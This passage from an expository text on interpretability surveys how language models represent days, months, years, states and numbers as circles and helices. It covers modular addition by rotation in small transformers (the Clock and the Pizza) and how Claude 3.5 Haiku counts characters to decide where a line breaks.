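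Extending the seasons example shows why the circle survives. We add one seasonal word for each season, such as "snow", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", with scores that follow the same rule as the seasons' scores. We then set all the scores between the four seasons to 0. The eigenvalue of the two wave patterns is now about 1.62, and the seasons still form a square, with sides 67% as long as before. With ten seasonal words for each season, the sides are 92% as long. The square survives because the word vectors have to fit all the seasonal words at once, and a small block of missing scores changes the leading patterns very little. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the missing block, so the test needs embeddings with fewer dimensions than words.

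Karkada and colleagues also recovered the months' circle from a table of just the months and ten strongly seasonal words. They couldn't recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. This is good evidence that the circle depends on seasonal information spread across the vocabulary.

### Years and states

Years lie on a line with two ends, so their waves don't have to fit a whole number of cycles. The theory predicts that years form an open, rippled curve, and they do in both the Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma's activation vectors. In the embeddings, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, presumably because so many articles discuss those years. Gemma splits numbers into digits, which makes its vectors for years such as 1735 and 1835 more similar than the theory predicts. A linear probe can recover the year because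 a sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave makes the approximation more accurate.

The theory treats places the same way, using distance on a map instead of an interval in time. Research on the latitudes and longitudes of cities motivated this part, but the test used the 48 contiguous US states. If the score of two states depends only on the distance between them, the strongest patterns should vary slowly across the map, and they do in word embeddings, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma. The comparison is loose, because the researchers chose the two settings of their formula by eye and left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which reflected how many tokens a state's name has. Still, the result suggests that text statistics alone can produce something like a map.

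The theory has predicted shapes better than sizes. Its derivation, like Nava and Wyart's, covers only word embeddings, so the match with Gemma is evidence, but not proof, that the same statistics matter there.

### Distance along a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distances on such curves mean. They assume that each value of a variable, such as each date, has its own point on a manifold and that nearby dates have nearby points. They also assume that, for dates close together, cosine similarity falls with the square of the distance d between them:

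cosine similarity ≈ 1 − c d²

If the vectors have length 1, the squared length of the step between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, or 2c d², so the step's length is √(2c) × d. Adding up many small steps gives a distance along the curve that is proportional to the distance between dates, however much the curve bends. The straight-line distance across a bend would be misleading.

Modell and colleagues tested this on a text-embedding model from OpenAI. For dates of the year, distance along the loop correlated at 0.97 with the time between the dates. Colours followed the order of the colour wheel, but the fit was weaker. They had to keep only the first few principal components to get these results, and they found clear structure in the ones they left out.

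GPT-2 represented years in nearly perfect order, but with recent years further apart. After seeing this, Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. If only the interval between years mattered, the two steps would be equal. The two groups studied different models and ranges of years, so the symmetry may hold well in Wikipedia and poorly in what GPT-2 learned.

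Modell and colleagues also plotted the weekdays and months from Mistral in three dimensions, and found that the circles Engels and colleagues had shown weave up and down, roughly as the theory of waves predicts. They suggest that this bending is useful. On a flat circle, March and September average to the centre, and so do June and December. A single dot product therefore can't give high readings for March and September and low readings for June and December. Adding a wave with two cycles a year makes this possible. Extra dimensions could therefore help later layers, but Modell and colleagues didn't test whether any layer reads them.

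### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

As with the trees of categories, knowing where the circle comes from doesn't tell us whether a language model computes with it. One way to find out is to look at the points between the days. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation vector for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

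Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this kind of test, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the vector in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. They then had the model predict an hour from prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. A push of the same size outside the circle's plane, along the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

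Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors mostly stayed near the angle of one of the two days. As the two days became more equally likely, the vectors moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. In ordinary web text, most of the spread in the day vectors comes from context that shifts all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the vectors formed seven separate clusters.

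They conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that steering a late layer along the curve changes the output smoothly. However, the output changes in steps when the steering starts in an early layer. Weekdays are discrete in the world too, so this result may not apply to colours or ages. The order of discrete states could still be useful, since a network could step from one state to the next without using the points between them.

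### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by stepping round the circle. For intervals of up to one cycle, it answered 82% of month questions and 92% of weekday questions correctly. They patched small parts of the activation vector from one question into another and found that the model combines the starting month and the interval at the final token, in the feed-forward part of layer 18. The circle for the starting month is present at that month's token throughout the model. At the final token, information about the answer was present after layer 18, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

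At layer 18, the model represents an ordinary sum. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching between calendar questions and plain addition. When they copied the relevant part of the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from month questions into addition problems, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never output a month.

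These patches also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. The two numbers are the same point on a circle of 12 months, so a model that found the answer by rotating from August would not have distinguished them. For some questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it computed the correct sum, 30, but failed to convert it into a month.

This is strong evidence that Llama 3.1 doesn't do calendar addition by moving around the calendar's circle. It is compatible with the edits by Engels and colleagues, which changed the starting day or month before the model had added anything. The model can read August from the circle, convert it to 8, and then add without using the order of the months on the circle. It is still unknown whether the conversion uses that order, or how the model turns 14 into February. Nobody has repeated these patches in Mistral, and Feucht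 and colleagues tested only questions about adding an interval, not questions that count backwards or ask how far apart two months are.

The circle might also help a model with tasks other than arithmetic, such as predicting seasonal words. "Snow" should be more likely after "December" and "January" than after "July". With the months in a circle, one direction for wintry words could give every month a suitable score through a single dot product, including months for which the training data gave little evidence. This use of the similarity between neighbouring months is plausible because of the way the circle arises from seasonal words. Scrambling the months and checking the model's predictions of seasonal words would test it, but experiments so far have concentrated on calendar arithmetic. For that task, Llama 3.1 adds on other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12.

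## Adding numbers by rotation

If the digits 0 to 9 sit 36 degrees apart around a circle, adding 9 means turning nine steps. A full turn leads back to the same digit, so the turn always ends at the last digit of the sum. This is closer to Shea's three-neuron adder than the earlier cases are, because one rule places every number and one operation gives the right answer for every pair. But the operation is harder than summing two firing rates, because adding two vectors doesn't add their angles.

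### How angles add

Give each number a the angle 36a degrees, so that its vector is (cos 36a°, sin 36a°). In the sum 36 + 59, the angle of 36 is 1,296 degrees. That is three full turns plus 216 degrees, the same place as 6. The angle of 59 is five full turns plus 324 degrees, the same place as 9. Together they make

216 + 324 = 540 = 360 + 180

and 180 degrees is five steps of 36, so the sum ends in 5.

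A network has the vectors for 6 and 9, (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.81, −0.59), but not their angles. Adding the vectors gives (0, −1.18), which points to 270 degrees, midway between the two, where 7.5 would be.

The network has to rotate one vector by the angle of the other. Write α and β for the angles. Rotating the plane by β takes (1, 0) to (cos β, sin β) and (0, 1) to (−sin β, cos β). The vector for α is cos α times (1, 0) plus sin α times (0, 1), so the rotation takes it to

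cos α (cos β, sin β) + sin α (−sin β, cos β)

The two coordinates of this vector are

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 6 and 9, the first coordinate is −0.81 × 0.81 − 0.59 × 0.59, which equals −1 apart from rounding error. The second coordinate is −0.59 × 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.59, which equals 0. The result is the point (−1, 0), at 180 degrees.

Every term in these formulas is the product of a number from one vector and a number from the other. Fixed weights and addition can't compute these products, but a transformer can form them through attention, whose weights depend on the tokens, or approximate them with the nonlinear units in its feed-forward layers.

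To choose an answer, the network can take the dot product of the result with the vector for each digit. This gives 1 for 5 but 0.81 for 4 and 6, so a little noise could change the answer. The network can widen this gap by using more circles. If it adds the dot products from three circles, on which the digits repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps, then 5 scores 3 and the next best digits score 0.5.

### A small network that learned to rotate

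In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer had learned addition modulo 113, which subtracts 113 from any total above 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised these pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

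The network used five circles, with frequencies k of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle, going from one number to the next turns the vector by k/113 of a full turn, so consecutive numbers are not neighbours. On the circle with k = 14, for example, 8 is next to 0 because eight steps make 112/113 of a turn. Similar vectors on a circle therefore don't stand for numbers of similar size, but addition only requires that each number correspond to a fixed amount of rotation.

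Nanda and colleagues checked each stage of the computation. The embeddings of the numbers consisted almost entirely of sine and cosine waves at six frequencies, of which the later stages used five. The step from the feed-forward units to the answer scores came down to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, with an error below 0.55%. Projecting the units' activity onto the cosine direction for k = 14 gave

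44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β

which is almost a multiple of the formula for cos(α + β). For each of the ten directions, the matching wave in a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variation.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores substantially raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. With the ten directions removed from the units' activity, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

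The weekday edits in Mistral didn't rule out a network that looks up a separate response for each position. Here a lookup table for pairs would fail, because 70% of the pairs never appeared in training, so training couldn't have set their entries correctly. The network had to learn a rule that covers every pair, and the formula above describes that rule.

Even so, the network seems to have started by memorising a table of answers. To follow the change, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the answer scores at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. Early on, this barely raised the loss. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes it raised the loss more and more, although accuracy on new pairs hadn't yet improved. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. This happened only with weight decay, which penalises large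 weights, or another form of regularisation. Both a table and a rotation can fit the training pairs, but the rotation does so with smaller weights. This is consistent with Shea's point that organised families take few resources.

### One circle, two algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that the same circle can be used in two different computations. One network had ordinary attention and used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other also arranged its number embeddings in circles, but its attention weights were fixed, so its attention couldn't multiply values computed from one number by values computed from the other.

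This second network starts from the average of the two vectors. For 6 and 9 on the circle of ten digits, the average is (0, −0.59), at 270 degrees. That is half of 540, and in general the average points either to half the sum of the angles or in exactly the opposite direction. The network then has to double the angle. For a vector (x, y) of length r at angle t,

|x| − |y| = r(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ r cos 2t

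so two absolute values are enough to approximate the cosine of the doubled angle. In the example they give 0 − 0.59 = −0.59. Doing the same with axes turned by 45 degrees gives the sine, which is 0. The result is (−0.59, 0), which points to 180 degrees and so to 5. A network with ReLUs can compute absolute values easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza, because the averages that belong to one answer fill a pair of opposite slices of the disc.

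On a single circle, the Pizza can't distinguish between sums of opposite numbers, because the numbers cancel. For example, 1 + 6 and 2 + 7 both average to (0, 0), although one sum is 7 and the other is 9. Using several circles reduces the problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When the researchers kept only one circle of the Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of sums correctly. With three circles, the Pizza network answered 91.4% correctly and the Clock network answered all of them correctly.

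This weak spot also helps show which algorithm a network uses. The Pizza's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, while the Clock's does not. With a single circle left in place, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

A plot of the number embeddings would look the same for both networks, so it can't show which computation a network performs. Each network places the numbers by a single rule, and its processing relies on that rule. The Pizza is also sensitive to the distance between the two input vectors, which is a relation between vehicles. But this distance only weakens some answers and represents nothing the task requires. So a network can respond to a relation between vehicles without using them as a map.

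Small design changes determined which algorithm a network learned. As the researchers let attention vary more with the input, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings in clean circles. Some of the others had embeddings along lines or twisted curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that these different solutions are all versions of one abstract algorithm.

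An observer can easily miss such a family when a network multiplies. Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to need waves of every frequency, which suggested a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to analysing the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If these six numbers are placed around a circle in that order, 60 degrees apart, then 2 is at 120 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their angles add up to 300 degrees, the position of 5, and 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 5. Each number's position is its logarithm, so adding angles multiplies the numbers, just as a logarithmic firing rate turned Shea's adder into a multiplier. On this circle 3 and 4 are on opposite sides, so an observer who expected them to be neighbours because of their size might mistake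 this organised family for a set of labels.

Networks that don't read tokens can also use this method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that learned to add numbers given as pictures combined waves using the same identities.

### A helix in large language models

Language models learn ordinary addition, where totals don't wrap around to 0 at 113, and they learn it alongside everything else in their training text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

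In GPT-J, the activation vectors of the numbers from 0 to 99 contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Along the direction in which the vectors varied most, their position changed almost linearly with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns into a generalised helix. Each number a gets nine coordinates: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A matrix then maps these coordinates into the activation space. With only one period, the shape would be an ordinary coil, which rises steadily with a as it turns. The numbers 36 and 46 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but differ in height and in their position on the circle with period 100.

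The researchers used some judgement in choosing the periods. They included a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten. The wave with period 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not with 361.

The paper tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by replacing the activation vector of one number in a sum with the fitted helix's point for a different number. It measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer, and compared that rise with the rise from copying in that number's whole activation vector or only its first nine principal components. It also repeated the test on other tasks. The table gives the rise at the most effective layer.

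| Task | Whole vector | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solving x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix preserves most of what the model uses for addition. Removing the helix dimensions also harmed performance about as much as removing the whole vector. On three of the other tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, so the model's number vectors probably have structure that the helix doesn't capture.

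A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked for the remaining 20%, so the numbers' positions follow from a rule, as Shea requires. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. This control differs from the test Artiga proposes because it scrambled the researchers' curve and didn't change the model's own arrangement of the numbers.

In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the final token. The feed-forward layers from 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and those from 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. It is unknown how layers 14 to 18 produce the sum's helix from the first two. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that step, and they point out that Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated it in the small network either. The gap is more serious here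 because the small network answered pairs that weren't in its training data, whereas a language model may have been trained on most two-digit sums many times. A lookup table that stores each sum's position on the helix would fit much of the same evidence.

The sum's helix also had less effect in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models. Llama's feed-forward layers multiply two lists of numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this lets the model use additional methods. The same multiplication could also supply the products that rotation needs, so we can't tell from the design alone which method the model uses.

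Circles are useful even to a model with a nearly straight line for numbers, because adding positions along the line is error-prone. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this kind of addition with GPT-J's own vectors. The line fitted very well, with an R² of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on a line of 100 that small errors lead to the wrong one. An animal that judges quantities can tolerate being slightly off, as Shea notes, but 94 is the wrong answer to 36 + 59. A circle of ten places spreads the last digits much further apart than the line does.

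GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with adding by rotation. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. Two answers that differ by 10 have the same place on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the line and the largest circle distinguish them. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against the other natural explanation, that the model failed to carry the one.

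### Rough size and last digit

A model that works out the last digit separately from the rough size of the sum would also typically make errors of exactly 10. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found these two separate computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's feed-forward layers with a large dictionary of sparse features, similar to a sparse autoencoder's, and traced which features activated which others on the prompt 36 + 59.

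One path approximated the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for that pair of digits, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for the digits 6 and 9 also activated in text that contained no written sum. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. The volumes counted from 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature therefore does part of an addition whether or not the sum is written out.

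A similar split between last digit and size appears when a model has to infer from examples what to add. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers in which the second was always the first plus some fixed amount. They traced most of the model's success to three attention heads, each of which used only six dimensions. Four of the dimensions tracked the last digit, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the other two tracked size. The model uses the same kind of code here even though no single token stands for the amount to be added.

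### A collection of rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that each important unit in a language model's later feed-forward layers has memorised a simple rule, and that the model adds by combining many of these rules rather than by a general method. They studied Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported the Clock in two of these models.

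One unit in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68 = 158, this is one of many small contributions to the answer's score. Other units respond to other properties, such as the first number being even or the result leaving a certain remainder when divided by a given number. If one unit adds a point to every answer in the nineties and another adds a point to every answer ending in 5, then 95 gets two points and every other number gets one or none.

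The researchers plotted each unit's activity for every pair of numbers and sorted the units by the type of rule their activity fitted. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly all of the model's performance, and 91% of these fitted at least one type. When the researchers switched off all the units of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia, switching off the 25 units per layer that best matched a given problem brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training, so Pythia seems not to have started with another method and replaced it later.

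These experiments show that the units matter, but their labels are less certain. The researchers chose the types by looking at the plots and counted a unit as a match if its activity overlapped with the rule by 60%. They acknowledge that their categories may reflect human ideas more than the model's representations.

The two accounts also overlap more than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark described a unit's input before its nonlinear step, and Nikankin and colleagues described its activity afterwards. Suppose a unit receives a wave with period 10 that peaks at 1 for sums ending in 5 and is 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6. If the unit subtracts 0.9 before a ReLU, it responds only to sums ending in 5, and a plot of its activity looks like a memorised rule. In GPT-J, replacing the inputs of the most important units with fitted waves of this kind preserved about 75% of the performance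 those units gave with their real inputs.

Nikankin and colleagues had already argued, in response to earlier work on such waves, that the waves are only part of a more complicated mechanism. That seems right for Llama, where the sum's helix is weaker. But if ten units respond to the ten possible last digits, and each receives the same wave shifted one step from the previous unit's, calling them ten memorised rules leaves out the wave they share.

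The patches that Feucht and colleagues made between calendar questions and plain sums suggest that Llama 3.1 doesn't keep a separate set of rules for each kind of question. The shared mechanism could be either a rotation or a shared set of rules. The sharing is also limited, since Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important units for each of the four arithmetic operations were unique to that operation.

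### Are lookup features labels?

Claude's feature for the digits 6 and 9 looks like an entry in a table, even if the numbers that feed it lie on a circle. A unit could implement such an entry by computing

ReLU(cos 36°(a − 6) + cos 36°(b − 9) − 1.85)

The two cosines add up to 2 when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, and to at most 1.81 for any other pair of whole numbers, so the unit responds only to this pair of digits. Its outgoing weights have to point to 5. The entry for 6 and 8 points to 4, but nothing in it determines where the entry for 6 and 9 should point, so a set of 100 such entries is nominal by Shea's standard.

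The organised family still lets each table entry cover many sums. All the numbers that end in 6 share a place on the circle with period 10, so a single entry covers 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The circle sorts the numbers into ten classes, which the table treats as labels. A model could therefore use an organised family to group numbers without using the order of the digits to add them.

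Such a table is also easy to learn, because there are only 100 pairs of last digits and ordinary text surely contains all of them many times. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained had to handle 12,769 pairs, and its training data included fewer than a third of them, so a general rule helped it much more.

However, finding a lookup feature doesn't prove that the model has a lookup table. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, shows that separate dictionary features can each cover part of a continuous curve, with neighbouring features active together. The features for digit pairs might likewise be parts of a smooth rotation that the dictionary has split up.

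A version of Artiga's test could distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers could shuffle the positions of the ten digits around the circle, fix them there, and retrain the rest of a small network on some of the digit pairs. A table would be about as easy to learn as before, since each entry depends only on its own two digits, but it would fail on the pairs left out of training. A network that had been using rotation would lose the rule that let it answer those pairs. If shuffling didn't change a network's accuracy on them, the network can't have been using the order of the digits.

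## Counting characters to decide where a line ends

Lines in source code, old emails and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict where a line ends in such text, a language model has to subtract the number of characters already in the line from the line width, then compare the result with the length of the next word. The text doesn't state any of these numbers. The model also can't see when a line is nearly full, as a person can, because it receives only a sequence of tokens, with no labels giving their lengths in characters.

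Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, the model predicted the correct line breaks with high probability by the third line.

### Does "aluminum" fit?

Their main example is a passage about chemical elements with a width of 50. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long, and the next word should be "aluminum". The space left is

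50 − 42 = 8

A space and "aluminum" take up nine characters, or ten with the full stop, so the model should start a new line. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin". With its space, "tin" needs only four characters, so it should go on the same line.

The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. One of them has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have needed four more, including the space. The width is therefore between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues didn't determine how the model combines such evidence from several lines.

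The researchers first traced which sparse features activated which others, the same approach that revealed two paths for 36 + 59. Features for the current character count and the width of the previous line activated features for the space remaining. Those features, together with one for the word "aluminum", activated a feature that predicts a line break. The researchers then studied the geometry behind each step.

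### From token lengths to a count

The embeddings already contain information about each token's length. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 lay roughly around a circle, with a ripple in a third dimension. Three dimensions captured 70% of the variation.

Attention heads in the first two layers then add up the lengths. A simplified head shows how this could work. Suppose it gives 5% of its attention to each token since the last line break and the rest to the break itself. The break contributes nothing, and every other token contributes a vector in one fixed direction, with a length equal to its number of characters. If each word in the example is one token, counted with the space before it and any comma after it, the head's output has length

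0.05 × (7 + 5 + 7 + 7 + 4 + 5 + 7) = 0.05 × 42 = 2.1

The output is proportional to the count. But a head's attention has to add up to 100%, so this head would stop working after 20 tokens.

The real heads each contribute part of the estimate. One head in the first layer attends to the line break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it attends to the break, the line must be short, so its output points to counts between 5 and 20. After that, the line has about eight tokens, or 40 characters, so its output points to 40. The head adjusts this estimate down if the tokens are shorter than average and up if they are longer. Other heads move their attention away from the break earlier or later. Five heads in the first layer together estimate the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

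### A curve in six dimensions

After the second layer, a linear probe can predict the count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a winding curve, similar to a helix, rather than a straight line. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The output of each head in the first layer lies almost on a straight line, and the outputs of several heads with different switching points add up to the curve.

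Interventions show that the model uses these dimensions. In an early layer, the researchers removed the dimensions that contain the curve, and the model got much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly any worse at predicting other tokens. They also changed the count in the aluminum example by subtracting the average vector for 42 and adding the average for another count. Editing six dimensions in three early layers at the last two tokens was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

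The count is approximate at this stage. Probes trained on the second layer's output typically miss by about five characters, which could easily lead to the wrong decision about "aluminum". The representation becomes more precise over the next two layers.

### Ten features along the curve

The sparse features also describe this curve. In a dictionary of ten million features, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that respond to the character count, each over its own range. Together, the overlapping ranges cover the curve. At the word "called", for example, one active feature covers counts from about 35 to 55 and another covers about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features represent larger counts less precisely, similar to how brains represent numbers.

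For most character counts, two or three of these features are active, and their relative strengths specify a position between them. When the researchers rebuilt the activation vectors from the ten features alone, they recovered nearly the whole curve, with slight kinks near the features. Because their activity is graded, the ten features can represent 150 counts instead of only ten ranges.

An older example comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In 2020, researchers described a family of its units that detect curved lines. Each unit responds most strongly to curves at one orientation and gradually less as the curve rotates away from it, and together the units cover all orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors, some of which fill gaps between the original units.

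Dictionaries of different sizes divided Claude's count into similar ranges, which suggests that the division isn't arbitrary. But some features also depend on the line width. Three features cover roughly the same counts, from about 20 to 45. One responds at every width, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds most when the line is nearly full.

### Why not a straight line?

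If a model stored 150 counts along one direction, and noise required neighbouring counts to be at least one unit apart, the vector for 150 would have to be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale activation vectors before most computations, which would remove much of this difference in length. GPT-J's nearly straight line for numbers had a similar problem with resolution. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would avoid this problem, but it would use 150 dimensions, and 42 would be no closer to 43 than to 150.

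A straight line also makes comparison difficult. Attention compares two vectors by their dot product, and on a single line this just multiplies the two numbers. A count of 48 with a width of 50 would give 2,400, while the same count with a width of 150 would give 7,200, although that line still has plenty of room. On a circle, the dot product depends on the difference instead. If each character turns the vector by 2 degrees, a count c and a width w have the dot product

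cos(2° × (w − c))

which is highest when the two are equal, whatever the width.

But a single circle separates neighbours poorly, since 42 and 43 would have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Adding dimensions lets the curve bend more sharply. Suppose we add a second circle on which each character turns the vector twice as far. If θ is the angle between two counts on the first circle, their cosine similarity is now

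½(cos θ + cos 2θ)

This falls faster near θ = 0, reaches −0.56 at about 104 degrees and then rises to 0 at 180 degrees. Two counts that are 90 characters apart are therefore more similar than two that are 52 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call ringing, in Claude's count vectors. They also reproduced it in a simulation of 100 points in six dimensions, where each point attracted its near neighbours and repelled the others.

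Ringing comes from fitting many counts into a few dimensions, so the extra similarity between the vectors for distant counts doesn't reflect any similarity between the counts themselves. Similar vectors represent similar counts only over short stretches of the curve. The model can tolerate this because attention strongly favours the highest score when it turns scores into weights.

### Rotating one curve to meet another

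At each line-break token, Claude represents the line width by counting the characters since the previous break. The representations of different widths lie along their own curve. To detect that a line is nearly full, an attention head has to compare the width at the last break with the character count at the current token.

Gurnee and colleagues call the heads that do this boundary heads. Each one computes a query from the current token and a key from the line break, and its matrices rotate one curve relative to the other. In the example with one circle, a head could turn every count forward by 11 characters, or 22 degrees. Its score would then be

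cos(2° × (w − c − 11))

For a width of 50, this is cos 6°, or 0.99, at a count of 42, but only 0.37 at a count of 5, near the start of the line. For a width of 100 and a count of 92, it is again cos 6°, so the same rotation works for every width.

The real heads show this pattern clearly. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. One boundary head's matrices raise it to almost 1 for counts slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no pattern.

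A matrix can slide a curve along itself in this way only if the curve has a suitable shape. Curves made of waves have such a shape, because shifting the count by 11 characters rotates each circle by a fixed angle. The curves from the simulation have the same ripples but generally can't be shifted this way.

One head isn't enough, because its score is the same at equal distances on either side of its peak. In the example, 5 and 17 characters remaining are both six away from 11, so both score 0.98. A second head that shifts the count by 5 gives them scores of 1 and 0.91. Claude has sets of about three boundary heads with different shifts, and their combined output forms a new curve for the number of characters remaining. Two dimensions capture 92% of its variation. Removing those dimensions mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and changing the number of characters remaining in the aluminum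 example changed whether the model predicted a break.

### Comparing the space with the word

The model then has to compare the space remaining with the length of the next word. About 90% of the way through the network, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions. Suppose the first coordinate is the number of characters left and the second is the number the next word needs, including its space. The two versions of the example are then

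aluminum = (8, 9), tin = (8, 4)

The dot product with (−1, 1) is 1 for "aluminum" and −4 for "tin". If the model breaks the line when the result is positive, a single direction is enough to decide. The perpendicular arrangement matters because the model adds these vectors. If both quantities were added along one direction, the total for "aluminum" would be 17, the same as for a line with nine characters left and a word that needs eight.

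Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, using three dimensions. Given one position where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors occur because Claude can't always predict the next word. The researchers also acknowledge that their account doesn't fully explain how Claude handles words made up of several tokens. Claude also doesn't seem to compare every possible next word with the space left and give the line break the probability of all those that don't fit.

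### Character sequences that mislead the counter

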